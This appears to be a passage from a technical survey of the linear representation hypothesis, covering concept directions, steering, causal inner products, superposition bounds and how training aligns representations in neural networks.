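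In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car moving through a valley. The activations for the car's positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they instead moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled in places. Some of these lines also crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there.

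In language models, the points between two states may themselves be meaningful. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model whose numerical predictions formed a bell curve, moving the centre from 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight path made the distribution too wide by the time its centre reached 500, while following the curved set of activations kept the width nearly constant. The paper treats the widening as a failure of linear steering. The model may instead have reached a state of uncertainty between low and high numbers, as Gupta and colleagues found for sentences that left the day of the week open.

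How much a curved path helps depends on how strongly the activations curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial activations on patches of a sphere, and the advantage of its non-linear method over a straight step grew with the curvature. Comparisons in real models are harder to interpret. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the curved path changes only 64 components of the activations and keeps the rest of each prompt's information, while the straight path replaces the whole vector with a point between two averages. Some of the difference between the two methods could therefore come from the information the straight path erases rather than from its shape.

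## Mathematical reasons for and against linear directions

A general reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions would have to come from how networks compute and learn. Since 2023, researchers have proved several results of this kind, mostly about the last hidden layer, where the mathematics is easiest.

### What the output layer requires

The last step of a classifier gives each class $k$ a score, $w_k\cdot h+b_k$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The log-odds of two classes are therefore a linear function of the activations:

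$$\log\frac{P(j)}{P(k)}=(w_j-w_k)\cdot h+b_j-b_k.$$

The network labels an input of class $j$ correctly only if the logit for $j$ exceeds the logit for every other class $k$, and the cross-entropy approaches zero only if these differences grow without bound. Training therefore pushes the representations of any two classes to opposite sides of a hyperplane.

This is slightly weaker than separating each class from all the others at once. For example, suppose the last layer has one unit with activation $h$, and three classes lie at $h = -1$, $0$ and $1$, with scores $-2h$, $1$ and $2h$. Each class has the highest score at its own point, but no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two.

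As the example of the tiger, zebra, lion and cow showed, this argument applies only to the classes that the network has to predict, not to concepts such as "striped". It also does not apply to earlier layers, because the loss depends on them only through the non-linear layers that follow. If those layers can turn a non-linear arrangement into a linear one, the loss is just as low.

For earlier layers, Elhage and colleagues argue that linear features are convenient for the next layer to use. Each unit in that layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a non-linear code would take several. They also expect linear features to generalise better from limited data. But they call the inefficiency of non-linear codes an intuition, and give an example of a network that could use such a code.

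### Pairs of words

In a language model the classes are the words or word fragments in its vocabulary, so the softmax argument reaches any concept that distinguishes one word from another. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built a theory on this. Let $h(x)$ be the last layer's activations for a text $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the output weights for word $y$, so that

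$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(h(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big).$$

A concept like male → female has counterfactual pairs of words, such as man and woman or king and queen. The concept has a direction $\gamma_W$ if the difference for every pair, such as $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$, is a positive multiple of $\gamma_W$. This applies the claim of one consistent direction to output weights instead of activations.

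Two theorems connect this definition to probing and steering. The first is about *measurement*. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $h(x)\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. This is a positive multiple of $h(x)\cdot\gamma_W$, so the same direction predicts the choice within every pair. The second is about *intervention*. Changing gender without changing the language requires adding a different vector $v$ to the activations, with $v\cdot\gamma_W>0$ and $v\cdot\gamma_Z=0$, where $\gamma_Z$ is the direction for English → French.

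Suppose that four words have these output weights:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king $(0,0)$ | queen $(1,0)$ |
| French | roi $(1,1)$ | reine $(2,1)$ |

The gender direction is $(1,0)$ and the language direction is $(1,1)$. Adding $(1,0)$ to the activations raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding $(1,-1)$ changes only the gender.

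The two directions in the table are 45° apart, although gender and language can vary freely. Park and colleagues call such concepts *causally separable* and argue that the geometry should treat them as perpendicular. Ordinary angles can't be trusted here, because, as in the rescaled cup example, a change of coordinates can alter them without altering any of the model's probabilities. They therefore define a *causal inner product*, one that is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts, and estimate it as

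$$\langle u,v\rangle=u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output weights over the vocabulary. For the four words,

$$\Sigma^{-1}=4\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $\langle(1,0),(1,1)\rangle=0$, as required. It also converts the first kind of vector into the second, since $\Sigma^{-1}(1,0)=(4,-4)$ points along $(1,-1)$.

The estimate assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Even under this assumption, many inner products satisfy the conditions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

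Parallel differences stay parallel under any such change of coordinates. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a related theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, most of them from the analogy test by Gladkova and colleagues. For each pair of words, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and projected the difference between the two words' vectors onto it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, these projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. When they added the gender vector to the activations for "Long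 live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

That last result would be more impressive in an earlier layer. Only one linear step follows the edit, so it is easy to find a vector that favours "queen" over "king". The result is still informative because one vector works for many pairs without changing other concepts.

The definition also excludes many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words differs only in truthfulness, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. For instance, "king" and "queen" are also playing cards.

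### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular too

Under the causal inner product, the directions for most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular to one another, and Park and colleagues took this as support for that inner product. But random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in this model, are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016.

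*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested this objection on a later paper by the same group, which uses a similar inner product for hierarchies such as animal and mammal. The same near-perpendicular pattern appeared for categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for output weights that had never been trained. It also appeared for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in roughly opposite directions. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ strengthens this pattern because it spreads the word vectors as far apart as possible. With at least as many dimensions as words, it would make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the words meant.

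Right angles between concepts are therefore poor evidence for the causal inner product. Park and colleagues also found that related concepts, such as the language pairs, were not perpendicular. Random directions wouldn't explain this, but shared words might. French → German and French → Spanish both subtract the vectors of French words. If the lists use the same French words, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if every word's vector were random.

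The objection doesn't affect the main test, which checked whether differences for the same concept are parallel. In a space with so many dimensions, unrelated differences would be close to perpendicular, so the alignment within 26 concepts is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How training could align the differences

Park and colleagues define linear structure without explaining where it comes from. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation. In its model of language, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts. A text settles some of these concepts for the next word and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

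They give two reasons why a concept's differences should align. For the first, let $\Delta$ be the difference in output weights between "queen" and "king", and $\Delta'$ that between "woman" and "man". If the model gives both pairs the same log-odds in every text that leaves gender open, then

$$h(x)\cdot(\Delta-\Delta')=0$$

for all those texts. The two differences then have the same projection onto the space that the texts' activations span. The condition holds if all concepts are independent, which is unrealistic for ordinary language. And if both genders are equally likely overall, the log-odds are zero and so is the shared projection, in which case the theorem says nothing useful about the direction.

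The second reason comes from texts that do settle the concept. Suppose that texts requiring a female word have activations $(1,0)$ and those requiring a male word have $(0,-1)$. To predict correctly, the model needs a large positive $\Delta\cdot(1,0)$ and a large negative $\Delta\cdot(0,-1)$. In the simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues study, each pair contributes

$$e^{-\Delta_1}+e^{-\Delta_2},$$

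and gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\Delta_i(t)=\log\big(t+e^{\Delta_i(0)}\big).$$

If the differences for two pairs start at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.59 at $t=1$ and 0.98 at $t=10$, as both approach the direction $(1,1)$. This alignment comes from the path that gradient descent takes, an effect known as *implicit bias*. The loss alone doesn't require it, since $(10,30)$ and $(30,10)$ would also make the loss almost zero. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) examines implicit bias more generally for next-word prediction.

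The proof covers only the part of the training problem in which the texts determine the value of a single concept. The first version holds the activations fixed. The second trains them too, but requires the vectors to start perpendicular and equally long. Each kind of text also has its own freely adjustable vector, so no network has to compute the activations from words. Jiang and colleagues infer from this that linear structure doesn't depend on the model's architecture, but for the same reason their theory can't describe what happens inside a network.

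In simulations with three to seven concepts, where the models were trained on all possible kinds of text, the average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1.00. The similarities in LLaMA-2 were well below these, but the average change in activations between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences still aligned better with the word differences for French → Spanish than with those for unrelated concepts.

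### Fitting many features into few dimensions

One objection to linear representation is that a space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ perpendicular directions, and a language model surely needs to represent more concepts than it has units. The proposed answer is *superposition*, in which concepts use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so more than $n$ of them can fit.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

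The cost is *interference*. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a similarity of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, projecting onto the five directions gives

$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31.$$

Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative values with zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, their sum is the same vector that feature 2 alone produces at strength 0.62, and its projections onto features 1 and 3 are only 0.19. No decoder could tell the two cases apart without knowing which strengths are possible.

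Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of the five features is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in 8% of inputs. At 50%, this happens in 81% of inputs.

Garg and colleagues worked out in 2026 how far this can go. They assume that the activations are exactly a weighted sum of $m$ feature directions, that at most $k$ features are active at once, and that their strengths lie between −1 and 1. They then ask how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs so that a linear probe can read every feature to within an error of $\varepsilon$, for every allowed input. The answer is

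$$C_1\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk\;\le\; d\;\le\; C_2\,k^2\log m,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound also requires $\varepsilon>k^{3/2}\sqrt5/\sqrt m$, a mild condition when there are very many features.

To see where $k^2$ comes from, let $a_j$ be the direction that represents feature $j$ and $b_i$ the probe for feature $i$. The probe reads

$$\hat z_i=\sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

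Up to $k$ terms can interfere, so keeping each unwanted dot product below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the total interference below $\varepsilon$. Among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest cosine similarity is roughly $\sqrt{(\log m)/d}$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon/k$ takes about $k^2(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions.

For a fixed number $k$ of active features, the total number of features $m$ can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so lack of room is not a strong argument against linear directions. The number of features active at once is a bigger problem. Older results show that a non-linear decoder needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Increasing $k$ tenfold thus multiplies the required dimensions by about ten for a non-linear decoder and by nearly a hundred for a linear one. A network that is short of dimensions could therefore benefit from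 storing features linearly but reading them non-linearly.

Each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions, as $(1,-1)$ was to the language direction in the table of words, but the proof also shows that the feature directions needn't be nearly perpendicular to one another. These results describe what the best choice of directions can achieve on the worst allowed input. They don't show that training finds such an arrangement.

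### Alignment during training

Jiang and colleagues describe the outcome of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate the whole course of training for a simple case in which objects are square or circular and red or blue. They measure whether the change from circle to square has the same direction for red objects as for blue ones.

Let $a$ be the part of the change that is common to both colours and $e$ the part that reverses between them. The change is then proportional to $a+e$ for red objects and $a-e$ for blue ones. If $a$ and $e$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two vectors is

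$$\alpha=\frac{\|a\|^2-\|e\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|e\|^2}=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\|e\|^2}{\|a\|^2}.$$

One can compute $\nu$ for the inputs and for the target outputs in the same way. In a network without non-linear functions and with $L$ hidden layers, the last hidden layer ends up with

$$\nu=\nu_{\text{input}}^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_{\text{target}}^{L/(L+1)}.$$

Suppose the alignment is 0 in the inputs and 0.6 in the targets, so $\nu$ is 1 for the inputs and 0.25 for the targets. Training produces an alignment of 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.50 with four, and the alignment approaches 0.6 as more layers are added. Depth therefore improves alignment only if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. If the network predicts shape and colour as separate yes-or-no labels, $\nu_{\text{target}}$ is 0 and the alignment becomes perfect.

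Under a mild condition on the data, alignment rises above its final value and then falls back. With smaller initial weights, the peak is closer to 1 and the network stays near it longer. A network may therefore look perfectly aligned when training stops, yet lose some of that alignment if it is trained further.

These exact solutions need strong assumptions. The output weights must always be optimal for the current hidden layer, and the data must be symmetric between the two shapes and between the two colours. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to non-linear networks only for a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. With an S-shaped activation function, the results stay close to the linear ones. With a ReLU, alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and may be incomplete even with perfect labels if the inputs are badly aligned. They also prove that applying either function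 never strengthens the alignment at that moment and generally weakens it.

Yang and colleagues tested this last result in large models by removing the non-linear function from the block just before the activations they measured. In the image model DINOv3, the alignment of shape improved or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4, alignment improved for all 18 concepts, each a pair of languages such as English and Spanish. The accuracy of linear probes rose by only about one percentage point on average. The experiment supports the explanation only indirectly, because these models use a function that the proof doesn't cover, and removing it also changes what the block computes.

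### Recognising new combinations

Another argument for linear directions concerns the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. A model that has seen striped cups and plain shirts should also recognise a striped shirt. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that a demanding version of this ability requires linear structure.

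They consider a fixed image encoder and $k$ yes-or-no concepts, which give $2^k$ combinations. For each concept, gradient descent trains a linear classifier on some of the combinations. The theorem makes three demands:

- The classifiers must be able to express every combination.
- They must classify every combination correctly, including those left out of training.
- They must give exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from.

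A permitted set consists of either any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations of concepts, or one combination plus the $k$ others that each differ from it in a single concept. The activations for every combination must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing one concept must shift the activations at right angles to the shift from changing any other.

With two concepts, three of the four combinations are enough for training. Suppose the activations are

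$$\text{plain cup }(0,0),\quad \text{striped cup }(1,0),\quad \text{plain shirt }(0,1),\quad \text{striped shirt }(2,1).$$

Adding stripes moves the cup and the shirt in the same direction here, but it moves the shirt twice as far, so the effect isn't additive. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If training leaves out the striped cup, this boundary between striped and plain is the line $h_1=1$, which passes through the missing cup, so the cup falls on neither side. With the striped shirt at $(1,1)$ instead, training on any three of the pictures gives the boundary $h_1=0.5$, which classifies the fourth correctly.

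Additivity alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label a left-out object correctly. With the shirts at $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, stripes still add $(1,0)$ to both objects, but the change from cup to shirt is no longer perpendicular to the change from plain to striped. A classifier trained without the striped cup now puts the boundary at $h_1=1.5$ and mislabels that cup as plain.

The theorem gives a reason to expect additivity as well as separability, which few other arguments do. However, it depends heavily on the third demand, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. A useful model can get new combinations right without giving identical probabilities after every retraining. The proof also doesn't show that a model which generalises fairly well must be fairly linear.

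For that, they used existing image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They kept only the part of the activations that linear probes for the concepts use. A sum of one vector per concept explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation in that part, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity was about 0.54 between changes in the same concept and about 0.1 between changes in different concepts, compared with 0.32 for the latter in an untrained network. Models with more additive activations also did better on unseen combinations of concepts.

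The fit is moderate at best, because around half the variation is unexplained even in the part of the space most favourable to the theory. This is consistent with the study of 46 image models, in which concept directions often failed to carry over between settings. The correlation with accuracy may arise partly because better models do better on both measures.

### The wrong layer

Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Park, Jiang and their co-authors apply only to the last layer of a language model, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle. Probing and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. In one 28-layer model, both methods worked best at layer 15 for a group of behaviours that included flattery and refusal. The known non-linear representations, however, come most often from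 the last layer.

In image classifiers, by contrast, Alain and Bengio's probes did best at the last layer. But their labels were the classes that the network had to output, and a language model doesn't have to output the sentiment of a text. Its last layer has to favour particular next words, and broader properties may matter there only as far as they affect that choice. This would explain why such properties fade near the output, but not why they are linear in the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

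Yang and colleagues' theory describes intermediate layers, but in their linear networks alignment either rises or falls all the way from the input to the last hidden layer, so it can't peak in the middle. For now, the case for linear structure in middle layers rests mainly on experiments and the argument that the next layer can easily use linear features.

### Frequent facts

The theories also treat concepts more uniformly than real models do. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether a single linear function turns a middle layer's activations for the subject, $s$, into the last layer's activations for the answer:

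$$o\approx Ws+b.$$

This differs from a concept direction because $W$ can move each country a different way. They calculated $W$ and $b$ from the model's derivatives on eight examples per relation. To evaluate $W$ and $b$, they used them to edit the subject's activations, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, and counted how often such edits worked.

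The scores correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subject and answer occurred together in the training text, more than with the frequency of either alone. Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training the researchers could follow, it made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late. A few rarer relations were also linear, so frequent co-occurrence isn't strictly necessary.

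A model also learns frequent facts better, and the linearity scores rose with the model's accuracy on each relation. But learning a relation well doesn't seem to be enough to make it linear. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the relation between a company and its chief executive was not linear, even though the model had learned it well.

The result would fit the account by Jiang and colleagues, in which differences align gradually as training repeats the same distinctions, although their theory concerns pairs of words, not functions between layers. Merullo and colleagues only observed existing models. Testing whether repetition itself makes a relation linear would require training models on texts that differ only in how often they mention the same facts.
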